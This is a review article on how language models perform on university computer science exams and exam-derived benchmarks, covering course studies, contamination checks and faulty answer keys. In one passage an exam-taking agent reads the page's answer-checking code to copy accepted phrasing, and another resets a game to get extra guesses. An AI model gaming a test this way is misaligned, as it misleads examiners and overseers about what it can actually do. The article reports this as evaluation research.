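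Both papers compare the chatbots with the same past students. A chatbot's rise through the class therefore can't come from a weaker class.

### Where ChatGPT's seven points came from

These are the exam marks by topic for the two chatbots in both studies:

| Topic | Points | ChatGPT 2025 | ChatGPT 2026 | Copilot 2025 | Copilot 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and classes | 2 | 1.90 | 2.00 | 1.95 | 2.00 |
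| Strings, files and lists | 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.70 | 2.00 |
| Interfaces and abstract classes | 8 | 6.14 | 7.13 | 7.17 | 6.63 |
| Class hierarchy | 4 | 3.37 | 4.00 | 3.70 | 3.93 |
| Pictures of program output | 2 | 0 | 1.40 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Events, data streams and exceptions | 6 | 5.11 | 5.77 | 5.35 | 5.87 |
| Data structures | 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.60 | 2.00 |
| Long question with explanations | 6 | 4.30 | 5.70 | 4.65 | 5.05 |
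| Declaration of honesty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 33 | 23.82 | 31.01 | 27.13 | 29.49 |

ChatGPT gained 7.2 points, about 1.4 of them from the picture questions, which the researchers couldn't enter in 2025. ChatGPT-3.5 often lost track of which text a variable held and failed every question about stacks (lists in which the last item added is the first to come out). ChatGPT-5.2 had neither problem.

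The change also covers more than one year of progress, because the free ChatGPT in the first study ran on GPT-3.5, which dates from 2022. Copilot, which already ran on GPT-4 in the first study, gained only 2.4 points, one of them from the pictures.

In 2025 ChatGPT scored below three quarters of the students and Copilot slightly below the median. In 2026 ChatGPT (31.01), Claude (30.95) and Gemini (30.73) scored above the upper quartile, and DeepSeek (29.50) and Copilot came close. These results apply only to this course. The bachelor's thesis *Solving the “Databases” SQL Assignments with Language Models* found that ChatGPT and Copilot generally did worse than the spring 2025 students in Tartu's database course.

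No chatbot reached the top tenth of students. However, a chatbot's mark is an average over ten questions per topic, while a student sits one paper and may happen to get easier questions. Judging by the spread of ChatGPT's marks within each topic, its total on one random paper would typically be about 1.5 points above or below 31. It would probably have reached the top tenth on some papers and been close to the upper quartile on others.

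### Zero for a program that does not compile

In the programming tests, a program that doesn't compile gets zero. (Compiling means translating the code into a form that the computer can run, and the compiler refuses if the code breaks a rule of the language.)

In one of its three programs for test 1, Copilot wrote three single quotation marks in a row. Java needs a backslash before the middle one, so the program didn't compile, and Copilot's marks were 16, 16 and 0. In test 2, Claude left out an import, a line that tells Java where to find ready-made code, in one of its programs, and its marks were 0, 16 and 16.

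Claude's program would have earned full marks with the missing line added. Copilot's would have earned 15, because it also failed to reuse a method as the task required. The averages with and without these repairs are:

| | Test 1 as marked | Test 1 repaired | Test 2 as marked | Test 2 repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 15.75 | 15.75 | 15.00 | 15.00 |
| DeepSeek | 15.75 | 15.75 | 15.67 | 15.67 |
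| Gemini | 16.00 | 16.00 | 16.00 | 16.00 |
| Copilot | 10.67 | 15.67 | 16.00 | 16.00 |
| Claude | 16.00 | 16.00 | 10.67 | 16.00 |
| Students, mean | 14.61 | | 13.39 | |
| Students, median | 15.70 | | 14.75 | |

In the original marking, Copilot came last in test 1, averaging 10.67 against a pass mark of 12, and Claude came last in test 2. Copilot's average came from two perfect programs and one that received no marks. With the repairs, all five chatbots scored within a point of one another on each test.

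Zero is the right mark for someone who hands in a program without trying it. But a student in the test can compile and would have seen both errors immediately, so the repaired marks are a better guide for that student.

The rule also lowers the students' mean, which makes the chatbots look better by comparison. In 2025 ChatGPT's 14.65 on test 1 was just above the student mean, but on two of the three versions it scored below the lower quartile. In 2026 its 15.75 was more than a point above the mean but only 0.05 above the median. On test 1 the chatbots did about as well as a mid-ranked student, with little room to score higher.

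Each chatbot wrote each program only once, so its chance of writing code that compiles is hard to estimate. Two of the 30 programs (7%) failed to compile, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 22%. If all five chatbots failed on one program in 15, a set of three programs would include a failure 19% of the time, and about two of the ten averages in the table would be lowered, as happened. These results therefore give no reason to think that Gemini's code compiles more reliably than Claude's or Copilot's.

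ChatGPT would probably repeat two of its mistakes if it took the tests again, because it made each of them in every version of a test. In all three versions of test 1, neither ChatGPT nor DeepSeek specified the encoding of a file (the code that links its bytes to characters). In all three versions of test 2, ChatGPT made methods public that should have been private, as ChatGPT-3.5 had done a year earlier. The task only implies that these methods should be private, by saying that they should not be accessible from outside the class.

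The chatbots' programs also didn't look like beginners' work, so even a program that got full marks could make a teacher suspect that the student didn't write it. To sort a list in test 2, all five chatbots used a technique that isn't in the course's core material, and several used other shortcuts that the students hadn't learned.

### Interfaces, complete lists and pictures

Language models still had trouble with the exam questions about interfaces and abstract classes in 2026. An interface is a list of methods that a class implementing it must provide. An abstract class is an unfinished class, so a program can create objects only from other classes that complete it.

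One exam question shows a type called `Computer` with two methods that have no code, and asks whether it could be a class, an abstract class or an interface. Only an interface fits, because in an abstract class a method without code needs the keyword `abstract`. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Copilot each got this rule wrong in at least one question. DeepSeek, Copilot and Claude wrongly claimed that an abstract class must implement every method of its interface, when it can leave them to its subclasses.

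All five chatbots wrongly said that an interface can't contain variables of some kind. It can, although Java treats them as constants. Gemini accepted whole numbers and rejected only text. Copilot scored 6.63 out of 8 points on these topics, down from 7.17 in 2025, but the difference may be due to chance.

Asking a second chatbot would have caught few of these mistakes. In *Let AI Take Your Exams*, an account of a workshop, Anand (2026), who teaches an online data science course at IIT Madras in India, recommends trusting an answer only when two models agree. In tests on sorting customer messages, one model was wrong 14% of the time, but two models that agreed were wrong 3.7% of the time. This works if the models make different mistakes. In Tartu, four of the five chatbots lost the same number of points on the question set about variables in interfaces. Four also lost the same number on data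 streams, where they made the same mistake.

The chatbots also tended to stop at one answer when the question asked for all of them. A long question might show a program with gaps and ask for every word that fits, and the chatbots would suggest only `public` for a gap where other keywords were also valid. This may be because programmers who ask chatbots for help normally need only one working solution. When the chatbots' answers were right, their explanations were generally good too.

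The chatbots did worst on the picture questions, which show the output of a Java graphics program. The researchers gave them each question as a screenshot. ChatGPT averaged 1.4 points out of 2, Claude 1.2, Copilot 1.0 and Gemini 0.8. One chatbot described a black square at the bottom and a red circle at the top when the picture showed the reverse. In other questions, the chatbots got the code and had to pick the matching picture. They often described the output correctly but couldn't find it among the options, so they had trouble reading the pictures, not the code.

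### Why whole programs went better than short questions

Lepp and Kaimre found that in both years the chatbots did better on the long programming tests than on the short exam questions. They conclude that conceptual reasoning remains harder for the chatbots than writing correct code.

Another, simpler reason seems to be that the exam was harder for everyone, although only the students had a time limit. The median student got 98% of the points on test 1, 92% on test 2 and 83% on the exam, while Gemini got 100%, 100% and 93%.

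The errors suggest another explanation, which the study didn't test. Many of the chatbots' mistakes about Java's rules would do no harm in a program. A programmer who thinks that an abstract class must supply every method of its interface will write all the methods, and the program will work. One who thinks that interfaces can't contain variables will put them somewhere else. These mistakes lose marks in an exam because the questions test the rules directly.

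The test description lists the classes and methods a program must have, but the chatbot is also free to write them in whatever way it handles best, as it did with sorting. The short questions don't allow that freedom, and some give full marks only for a complete list.

### A functional programming course in OCaml

Java is among the most widely used languages, so models have been trained on a great deal of it. Zhang, Pientka and Si (2026) tested nine models on material from a second-year course at McGill University in Montreal that uses OCaml, which has far less published code than Java (*Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course*).

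The researchers built three sets of problems. The first has ten homework assignments with 53 tasks in all, and each model got a whole assignment at once. The second has 150 faulty programs that students wrote, divided equally among syntax errors, type errors (such as using text where the program needs a number) and logical errors. The third has 50 questions about concepts, taken from exams and exam preparation.

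Each model answered every problem five times. The compiler and an autograder checked the homework code, and code that didn't compile got zero, as in Tartu. Two experienced teaching assistants then judged whether the code followed the instructions. An answer reached the top level, called Mastery, only if it was correct, used the required method and contained nothing superfluous. These are the shares of answers at that level for the best three models and one small one:

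| Model | Homework | Syntax errors | Type errors | Logical errors | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 73.6% | 82.4% | 80.2% | 72.4% | 80.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.3% | 78.4% | 72.0% | 68.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 81.2% | 75.6% | 67.2% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.8% | 42.4% | 40.8% | 37.6% | 16.8% |

Much of the gap in the homework column comes from code that failed to compile, which happened with 67.9% of Llama's answers and 11.7% of GPT-4o's. Among the answers that did compile, about 79% of GPT-4o's and 49% of Llama's reached the top level. That gap is still wide, but much smaller than the one across all answers, where the figures were 70% and 16%.

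For the syntax and type errors, the models also received the compiler's error message, as they would from a student trying to fix Copilot's faulty program in Tartu. The best three models repaired about three quarters or more of these programs perfectly, and a few more of their repairs worked but included needless changes. One more request would therefore often turn code that gets a zero for not compiling into code that gets a good mark.

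The OCaml results don't support a general rule that models write code better than they answer questions about it. Counting only the top level, Claude and GPT-4o fit the Tartu pattern, with about 70% on the homework and 60% on concepts. But a correct explanation that rambled dropped one level, to Proficient. If both levels count, GPT-4o gets 73% on the homework and 72% on concepts, and Claude gets 75% and 78%. The reasoning model o3-mini did better on concepts on either count.

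All the models had trouble with the last two assignments, which ask for parts of a small programming language, such as a program that works out the types in other programs. For most models, the top-level share was two to three times higher on basic homework than on these assignments, where the weakest models never reached the top level.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the best models score more than 90% on common collections of short Python problems, but they don't attribute the whole difference to OCaml, because their tasks came in bundles and their markers also judged quality. A fair test of the language's effect would set the same assignments in OCaml and Python. The homework also dates from 2022, so the models may have seen it in training.

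There were five answers to every problem, but the study reports only the share of all answers at each level, so it doesn't show how many problems a model solved every time.

### Stronger models, and agents with a browser

The Tartu tests used the chatbots that students used, not the strongest available. In *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored below the larger Claude Opus 4.5 on most of the exams. By late 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had released GPT-6. *MIT report says AI can now complete most university assignments* (Cullen, 2026) describes an August 2026 report that found AI can credibly do most of the work assigned to undergraduates.

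The Tartu tests couldn't measure much of this progress because Gemini already had full marks on all six programs, and a stronger model could beat ChatGPT's exam mark by at most two points. Newer models have the most room to improve on the exam questions about pictures and interfaces.

In the workshop in June 2026, Anand let an agent take a ten-question online exam. An agent is a program in which a language model works through many steps on its own, here by running code and operating a web browser. This agent was OpenAI's Codex, running on GPT-5.5. Codex shares only its name with the 2021 model. Anand had written the exam for the workshop, so no students sat it for a grade.

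*How Codex Took the Exam* reconstructs two runs from their logs. Anand gave the agent the link and told it to solve the exam. It got 9 out of 10, losing a mark on a question that an outside service had to check, because the service rejected the access code. A student's agent, told to keep trying each question until the answer was right, got 10. At list prices the two runs would have cost $2.66 and $2.21.

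The exam page had a button that checked each answer, and the agents used it repeatedly. They also read the page's source code, including the code that checks answers. One question gave scores for 21 pieces of a prompt and asked for the shortest combination that met a target. Anand's agent first treated the scores as percentages. After the page rejected its answer, it read the checking code, found that the scores had to be converted first, and solved the question.

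Some solutions required real problem solving. One question supplied 1,000 Python files, only one of which made no calls to nonexistent functions. The agent's first filter missed some of the subtler fake functions. The agent then found that all the files were variations on the same template, so the real function at each place had to be the most common one. Only one file had the most common function at every place.

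Other marks are poor evidence of knowledge. On a question about a misleading chart, the agent gave a correct explanation but not in the accepted wording, so it looked up the accepted phrases in the source code and pasted one in. In a game that ended after three wrong guesses, the student's agent used up its guesses, then found a command that reset the game.

The scores of 9 and 10 therefore measure how well an agent can work with an exam that checks itself, which is closer to pass@k with feedback than to the single first answer in Tartu. They are also weak evidence of how dependable the agent is, because the two runs had different prompts and the page gave each user different versions of the questions. In *If a bot passes your exam, what are you teaching?*, Anand reports that Codex solved one question from the real course exam in all three tries, but an agent that succeeds only half the time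 would do that one time in eight.

A student's mark can be far below what AI tools can achieve, as one real exam shows. Anand (2026), in *TDS Jan 2026 ROE*, tried ChatGPT and Codex on the 13 questions originally planned for an online exam in which students may use AI. ChatGPT solved five from the pasted text, four more once it had the right files, and two others after some nudging. Codex solved another in 10.5 minutes but failed after an hour on the remaining one, which required collecting codes from other students.

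About 430 students then took the exam, which also included some older questions. One of the questions that ChatGPT had solved from the pasted text was solved by only nine students, and only four solved the one that took Codex ten minutes. The page had a button for copying a question into ChatGPT, but about 100 students never clicked it and another 100 clicked it once. Anand thinks many students panicked over the first two questions, as he did when he first saw them.

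## Old exam questions collected into public benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that anyone can give to each new model. Many researchers build benchmarks from old exams, which saves them from writing questions and lets different groups compare scores. But old exam questions usually come without the students' marks, and the questions may have been in a model's training data.

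### Data structures exams from Tel Aviv

Researchers at Tel Aviv University collected 883 questions from 57 data structures exams the university set between 2001 and 2018. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures* describes how they reduced these to a 200-question test.

They first dropped 331 questions that had no solution, which left 552. They then set aside 175 open questions, which ask students for a long written answer, and drew 200 at random from the other 377. The published percentages fit a split of 170 multiple-choice questions and 30 closed questions, which ask for one short answer such as an algorithm's running time.

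Before this selection, GPT-4 had translated the questions and answers from Hebrew into English, and the researchers had briefly checked the translations. A translation error they missed would count as the model's mistake.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered each question five times with each of two prompts. The table shows the share of single answers that were right and the share of questions on which at least three of the five answers were right:

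| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, single answers | 56.71% | 61.53% |
| Multiple choice, at least 3 of 5 | 57.94% | 63.53% |
| Closed questions, single answers | 46.67% | 49.33% |
| Closed questions, at least 3 of 5 | 43.33% | 46.67% |

A program could mark the multiple-choice answers by comparing option numbers. This didn't work for the closed questions, because the same answer can be worded differently, such as "O(n)" and "linear time". The researchers therefore marked half of those answers by hand. With only about 15 questions, the 95% confidence interval is roughly plus or minus 25 points.

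Guessing can explain why the models appear to do worse on closed questions than on multiple-choice ones. The average chance of guessing a multiple-choice answer correctly was 28%. The usual correction for guessing lowers the multiple-choice scores to about 40% for GPT-4o and 47% for Claude, no better than their scores on the closed questions.

The conversion also removed much of what the exams tested. In 253 of the 319 multiple-choice questions, students had to add a short explanation, but the benchmark scored only the chosen option. A student who chose the right option but explained it poorly would presumably have lost marks. The paper also gives no student marks, so it is unclear whether 57% would have been a good result in that course.

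Both models scored 65% to 80% on arrays and linked lists but 34% to 40% on amortized analysis, a method for finding the average time per operation over a long sequence of operations. The amortized analysis scores come from only 14 questions.

The researchers used model versions from June and August 2024, dated the paper April 2025 and posted it in April 2026. The scores were therefore out of date by the time most readers saw them, but the questions can still be given to newer models.

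Song, Diao and colleagues (2025) collected 2,419 computer science questions for *CS-Bench*, partly from exam papers, and translated them from Chinese into three other languages. In English, GPT-4o scored 71.9% on data structures and algorithms, 15 points more than on the Tel Aviv multiple-choice questions on the same subject. It scored 81.5% on knowledge questions and 57.8% on reasoning questions, so the difference between the two sets may simply reflect how many of each kind they contain.

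### Problems that teachers have used for years

For *Classroom Final Exam*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) chose problems that university teachers had used repeatedly in homework and exams. They argue that years of use expose ambiguous questions and wrong solutions, which newly written benchmark questions may still contain. The set has 449 problems from more than 20 fields, 144 of them with images.

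Seventeen annotators spent 945 hours reviewing the problems. They removed easy questions, yes/no and multiple-choice questions, and image problems that a model could solve without the image. The remaining problems distinguish better between strong models, but a score on them is not comparable to a mark in any actual course, where examiners include easy questions on purpose.

Gao and colleagues reduced each solution to a few values for marking. For example, one problem has a heavy block pushing a light puck towards a wall and asks how close the block gets, and the stored answer is the formula L√(m/M). A small model extracts the corresponding formula from the tested model's answer and compares the two. An answer counts as correct only if every value is right.

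To check this method, experts marked Gemini 3 Flash's answers to the 305 text questions. The comparison of values agreed with the experts 98% of the time and accepted only one or two wrong answers. When the same small model compared whole solutions instead, it accepted about 20, or roughly one in six of Gemini 3 Flash's wrong answers. Such generous marking can inflate a score when a model gets many tries, as in the MIT test.

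These are some of the scores from February 2026:

| Model | Text (305) | With images (144) | All (449) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.9% | 48.6% | 59.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.7% | 48.6% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.1% | 43.8% | 48.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.8% | 36.8% | 47.7% |
| Qwen3.5 | 48.5% | 45.1% | 47.4% |

Most of the problems are in physics and mathematics. Only 12 of the 305 text questions are in computer science, and the paper doesn't report a separate score for them. Such a score would be too imprecise to tell us much, since 60% on 12 questions has a confidence interval of plus or minus 28 points.

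Gao and colleagues also studied why Gemini 3 Flash failed. They split the solutions into steps and asked for one step at a time, supplying the correct results of the earlier steps. On problems it had failed, the model got 80% to 90% of the individual steps right. Solutions to these problems average about 11 steps, so a model that gets each step right 85% of the time, independently of the others, would solve the whole problem only about 17% of the time. Giving the model one correct intermediate result helped almost as much as giving it a long list of the sub-questions.

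The paper's scores only cover models up to February 2026, and newer models would probably do much better. On *PLE* (2026), a different test with 85 engineering tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores about 14% and Claude Opus 5.5 about 50%. Gao and colleagues also limited the models' reasoning to 16,000 tokens (pieces of words), which may have lowered the scores.

### How an exam question gets into a model

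Classroom Final Exam takes its problems from public course pages, so models may have been trained on the questions and their answers. When a teacher posts an exam and its solutions, students copy them to flashcard sites or to GitHub, a website where programmers share code. AI companies collect text from the web and train a model to predict how it continues. If a question and its answer occur often enough in that text, the model learns to produce the answer, whether or not it could have worked it out.

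This leads to contamination, where test questions end up in a model's training data. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an experiment that measured the effect by deliberately training a small open model on test questions. Training on 15,000 clean examples gave an average score of 42.5% on six benchmarks. Replacing some of these examples with three copies of the benchmarks raised the average to 53.3%. Training on 1.2 million clean examples instead gave 61.2%, so a high score can come from contamination or from more clean training data.

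Contamination doesn't always raise a score. *Olmo 3* (2025) compares two matched training runs of an open model, one with the test questions left in the training data and one with them removed. Some scores were clearly higher with the questions left in, but others were not. On one set of programming problems, the model scored close to zero in both runs.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy questions are more likely to leak, because hard ones come from specialists and circulate less. But a leaked answer helps little if the model could have solved the question anyway. *BenchChecker* (2026) studied tests in which models repair faults in real software, and estimated the drop in success due to contamination at about 20% for easy faults and 40% for medium ones. Together, these claims mean that a few leaked hard questions may distort a score more than many leaked easy ones.

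### Looking for leaked questions

The most direct check is to search the training data for the test questions, but usually only the company that trained the model can do this. *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* criticises how OpenAI did it for GPT-4. OpenAI took three random stretches of 50 characters from each question and looked for exact matches, a search that could easily miss a question with its names and numbers changed. Some benchmarks include a marker string so that companies can find and exclude them, but BIG-bench, a large benchmark with such a marker, still ended up in GPT-4's training data.

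Outsiders can test for memorisation by comparing a model's scores on questions published before and after its cutoff, the date when its training data ends. GPT-4's cutoff was September 2021. On Codeforces, a website for programming contests, it could regularly solve easy problems from before 5 September 2021, but none from after 12 September. The ability to solve easy problems should not depend on a one-week difference in publication date, so GPT-4 had presumably memorised many of the older solutions.

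Roberts, Thakur and colleagues made this comparison on a larger scale in *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*. They used Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023 and problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles whose answer is usually a single number. They also counted how often each problem's name or number appeared on GitHub.

For problems from before the cutoff, the GPT models did better on those that appeared more often. For GPT-4, one step up on a logarithmic scale of GitHub mentions raised the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 47.8% on Project Euler and by 4.5% on Codeforces. One step would raise an even chance of success to about 60% on Project Euler, where a memorised number is enough to solve a problem, but to only 51% on Codeforces, where GPT-4 had to write a program.

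Among Codeforces problems from after the cutoff, GPT-4 did no better on the popular ones, although it should have if popular problems were simply easier. The Project Euler comparison is less informative because no model solved any of the 73 later problems. Roberts and colleagues found no significant change in the difficulty or topics of the problems after the cutoff, though they acknowledge that an unmeasured difference could remain.

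Newer models show the pattern less consistently. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 14.4% higher on competition problems from before its cutoff, but the differences for OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 were smaller. *ReasoningWeekly* (2025) found no significant difference on word puzzles from a weekly radio-style challenge.

The comparison needs questions from before and after a model's training cutoff. Gemini 2.5 Pro's cutoff was so late that only 20% of the competition problems came after it. The Tel Aviv questions all date from 2018 or earlier, so the method can't work for them, though few of the English translations are likely to have been online.

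A third check is to reword the questions. *Beyond Surface-Level Similarity* (2025) reports that a model's score on MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, fell from 82% to 64% after rewording. Scores on school mathematics problems and short programming tasks fell by about 8 points. A model could lose points this way because it had memorised the original wording or because it misunderstood an awkward rewording.

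Changing the numbers in a question is a better test for contamination than adding an irrelevant sentence, because it leaves the method the same but makes the memorised answer wrong. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) cites performance losses of up to 65% from a single irrelevant clause as evidence of contamination, but such a clause could also distract a model that had never seen the question.

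Finally, researchers can search the web for the question. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, put questions and their answers into Google and had a model judge whether the results contained the same question. They did this for 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. These are the four that come from student exams, with the average accuracy of ten models:

| Benchmark | Questions found online | Accuracy on those found | Accuracy on the rest |
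|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 45% | 85% | 75% |
| ARC (school science) | 39% | 90% | 87% |
| SAT (school mathematics) | 24% | 74% | 79% |
| AQuA (algebra) | 17% | 74% | 76% |

Most of the other eight had 6% or less of their questions online, probably because exam questions end up on study sites and specially written ones mostly don't. The search missed many questions that people could find by hand, so the true shares are probably higher.

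The models did much better on the MMLU questions that were online than on those that were not, but this was not true of the algebra or SAT questions. A model has not necessarily memorised a question just because many students have copied it. Removing the questions found online did not change the ranking of the ten models, so contamination seems to have raised their scores by similar amounts.

Song and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts a text. A low value can mean that the model has seen the text before. Their English multiple-choice questions had a perplexity of 11.9, against 9.5 for MMLU, and they conclude that leaks are rare. But they used Llama 2 7B, a small model whose training data may differ from GPT-4o's, and the English text was a new translation that no model could have seen word for word.

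Every method of checking for contamination can miss something, so a negative result doesn't prove that a benchmark is uncontaminated. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends reporting such a result as limited by the method and by what the researchers could access.

### Faulty questions and wrong answer keys

Teachers usually notice a bad question when students complain or when the best students get it wrong. A benchmark may have no such check. Balepur and colleagues found that 23% of 39 multiple-choice data sets reported no quality control.

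Models then checked the 12 benchmarks against 19 rules that educators use for writing questions, such as having one right answer and plausible wrong ones. The exam-based benchmarks broke fewer rules than those written by crowd workers or programs. Across all 12, the tested models correctly answered 75% of the questions that broke two or more rules and 83% of the others. Discarding the faulty questions moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third place to first and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from second to fourth.

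Attempts to fix a benchmark can introduce new errors. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, with extra wrong options written by a language model. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The right answer is "zero", but one of the new wrong options, "does not change", means the same thing. The share of questions in which the checking models judged a supposedly wrong option to be correct rose from 10% to 22%.

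Students' results on Brazil's national exam, ENADE, can reveal a lot about faulty questions. ENADE tests students near the end of their degrees, and 10,119 took the computer science exam in November 2021. The specialist part had three open questions and 27 multiple-choice questions.

The organisers cancelled two of the 27 questions after the exam. They dropped six more because few students got them right and those who did were no better overall than the rest. On each of the six, at most 20% of students chose the official answer, no more than blind guessing among five options would give. On four of them, students who chose it scored slightly lower on the whole exam than students who didn't, which can happen when a question is misleading or its answer key is wrong.

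Mendonca (2024), in *Evaluating ChatGPT-4 Vision on Brazil's National Undergraduate Computer Science Exam*, gave GPT-4 a screenshot of each question in Portuguese. It answered 13 of 19 multiple-choice questions correctly (68.4%) and averaged 54.2% on the open questions. Its weighted total was 66.3, which put it in the top 10% of students. The average for all students was 36.7.

Counting the six dropped questions as well, GPT-4 disagreed with the official key on ten of 25. Mendonca handled these in stages:

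1. He told GPT-4 the official answer and asked it to reconsider. It switched to the official answer on four questions.
2. On the other six, it still disagreed, so at least two computer scientists reviewed each question without knowing one another's opinions.
3. The experts all agreed with the key on three of the six. On the other three, they disagreed with one another, and some considered the question invalid.

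The review could not raise GPT-4's score because only its first answers counted. Mendonca treated the four questions on which GPT-4 switched to the official answer as the model's mistakes, but the experts never saw them. A model may accept an official answer because it is official, so switching is weak evidence that the key was right. The experts also saw the key, which may have influenced them, but they disagreed with each other on half of the questions they reviewed.

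The organisers had already dropped six questions, including two of the three disputed ones. They had kept the third, which about 42% of students got right. Those students tended to do well on the whole exam, so the results did not point to a fault. Checking student statistics and asking experts can therefore catch different faults.

Mendonca also argues that GPT-4 could not have seen the exam, because its knowledge ended in January 2022 and the organisers published the answer key in March. But students had taken the exam two months before the cutoff, so the questions, and perhaps unofficial solutions, may have been online by then. GPT-4 took the exam only once, and with only 19 questions, its score of 68.4% is uncertain by about 21 percentage points either way.

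POSCOMP, an exam for admission to graduate study in Brazil, includes a question whose answer key seems plainly wrong. *Assessing the Capability of LLMs in Solving POSCOMP Questions* (Viegas, Gheyi and Ribeiro, 2025) tested four models on the 2022 and 2023 exams. The question concerns a computer that takes 60 nanoseconds to read its main memory and has a cache, a small, fast memory that holds the needed data 90% of the time. Candidates must work out how fast the cache has to be to reduce the average read time to 20 nanoseconds.

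If the computer always checks the cache first, the average access time is the cache time plus 10% of 60 nanoseconds, which is 6 nanoseconds. For the average to be 20, the cache must take 14 nanoseconds, which is option B, and all four models chose it. The official answer is C, 24 nanoseconds, which can't be right because a cache that slow can't bring the average down to 20. The models lost a mark for a correct answer, although Viegas and colleagues only suggest that the examiners check the question.

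Another POSCOMP question, about a sorting algorithm, was missing a symbol, and GPT-4 answered that none of the options was correct. When the researchers restored the symbol, GPT-4 chose the correct option.

A few questions with wrong answer keys hardly affect a score of 60%, but they matter when models get close to full marks. If 3% of the keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 97%. A model that scores 100% must have made the same mistakes as the examiners or seen the key.

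### Publishing the questions or keeping them secret

Publishing a benchmark lets other people find its faults. Three students exposed the problems in the MIT test within a day because they could read the questions and run the program. The errors in the Brazilian exams were also found because the organisers publish the question papers and answer keys.

Published questions can become less useful as tests over time, because companies may train on them and models may become good enough to solve nearly all of them. *OmniEdu* (2026) reports that a fairly small open model got full marks on 94.87% of the questions in GAOKAO-Bench, which collects questions from China's university entrance exam. Such a set can no longer distinguish between strong models. Students may also have practised on published questions, which would make their marks harder to compare with a model's.

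Keeping the questions secret avoids some of this. C-Eval, a Chinese benchmark of exam questions, kept its test set private from 2023, and users uploaded their models' answers to get a score. In July 2025, according to C-Eval's *Leaderboard* page, the organisers published the test set and stopped updating the ranking.

Outsiders can't check the answer keys of a secret set, so an error like the one in the cache question could go unnoticed for years. Roberts and colleagues add that separate private sets make research less open and lead groups to repeat one another's work. The questions also don't stay fully secret, because testing a model that runs on a company's computers means sending them to that company.

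A third option is to use new exams and publish them afterwards. *JFinBench* (2026) takes its questions from the latest Japanese professional exams in fields such as accounting and tax, so the questions can be replaced as new exams appear. This suits universities, which write new exams every year. A department could test the current models on the day of the exam, as Bordt and von Luxburg did in Tübingen, and then publish the questions, the answer key and the share of students who got each question right.

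The drawback is that somebody has to repeat the work for every exam, and scores from different years are hard to compare because one exam may be easier than another. Students' marks help with the comparison if the classes are similar. If a model's score rises by ten points and the students' average does too, the exam probably got easier. The Tel Aviv set covers 18 years of exams but has no student marks, so it can't be used this way.

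## Question difficulty for models and for students at Peking University

At Peking University, several teachers run parallel classes of the same data structures and algorithms course, and each class sits a different final exam. Solving four problems may therefore be harder in one class than in another. Marks alone can't show which exam was harder, because the students differ too. In a study from August 2026, Yan and colleagues tested whether language models could provide an outside measure of difficulty. This works only if the same questions are hard for both models and students.

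### Eight problems for ten models and 120 students

In the first part, ten models sat one class's final exam of eight programming problems at the same time as its 120 students. The students' autograder also marked the models' programs, and a model whose program failed could use the feedback to repair it a limited number of times. The problems below are in order of the students' success:

| Problem | Students who solved it | Models that solved it | Difficulty index |
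|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95.8% | 10 of 10 | 0.044 |
| B | 88.3% | 10 of 10 | 0.093 |
| C | 83.3% | 10 of 10 | 0.057 |
| D | 79.2% | 10 of 10 | 0.045 |
| E | 25.0% | 10 of 10 | 0.120 |
| F | 5.0% | 9 of 10 | 0.176 |
| G | 1.7% | 9 of 10 | 0.273 |
| H | 0.0% | 1 of 10 | 0.682 |

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, measures how well two orders agree. Suppose students find four problems harder and harder in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, and a model's order swaps the middle two. The ranks then differ by 0, 1, 1 and 0. If d stands for these differences and n for the number of problems, the formula is

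ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

which here gives 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0. Only the ranks count, so the size of the gaps between problems makes no difference.

Between the models' and the students' pass rates, ρ was 0.866. The two orders never contradict each other in the table. The value is below 1 only because five problems tie at ten models and two tie at nine, and 0.866 is the highest value possible with those ties. (With ties, the formula above no longer holds exactly. The tied problems share their average rank, and ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks.)

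To separate the tied problems, Yan and colleagues calculated a difficulty index, in which a higher value means a harder problem. The share of models that failed makes up 60% of the index, the average number of attempts 20%, and the running time of the correct programs, as a share of the time limit, the other 20%. The index had a correlation of −0.905 with the students' pass rates. Both rank the problems in the same order of difficulty, except that B and D are swapped.

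For the easy problems, the index depends almost entirely on running time, which is a weakness because a correct program that runs slowly isn't necessarily difficult to write. B ranks as harder than D because the models' programs used 26.5% of the time limit on B and only 2.3% on D.

The models also did far better than the students. All ten solved E, which three quarters of the students failed, and nine solved G, which only two students solved. The models' pass rates could therefore help a teacher rank problems by difficulty, but they don't predict how many students will pass.

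### How little eight problems can settle

The models' pass rates could be arranged across the eight problems in 168 ways. Only one matches the students' order completely and only one reverses it completely, so if the arrangement were random, the chance of a correlation this strong in either direction would be 2 in 168, or 1.2%. Some agreement is therefore likely to be real, but its strength is much less certain, as a rough 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.4 to 0.98.

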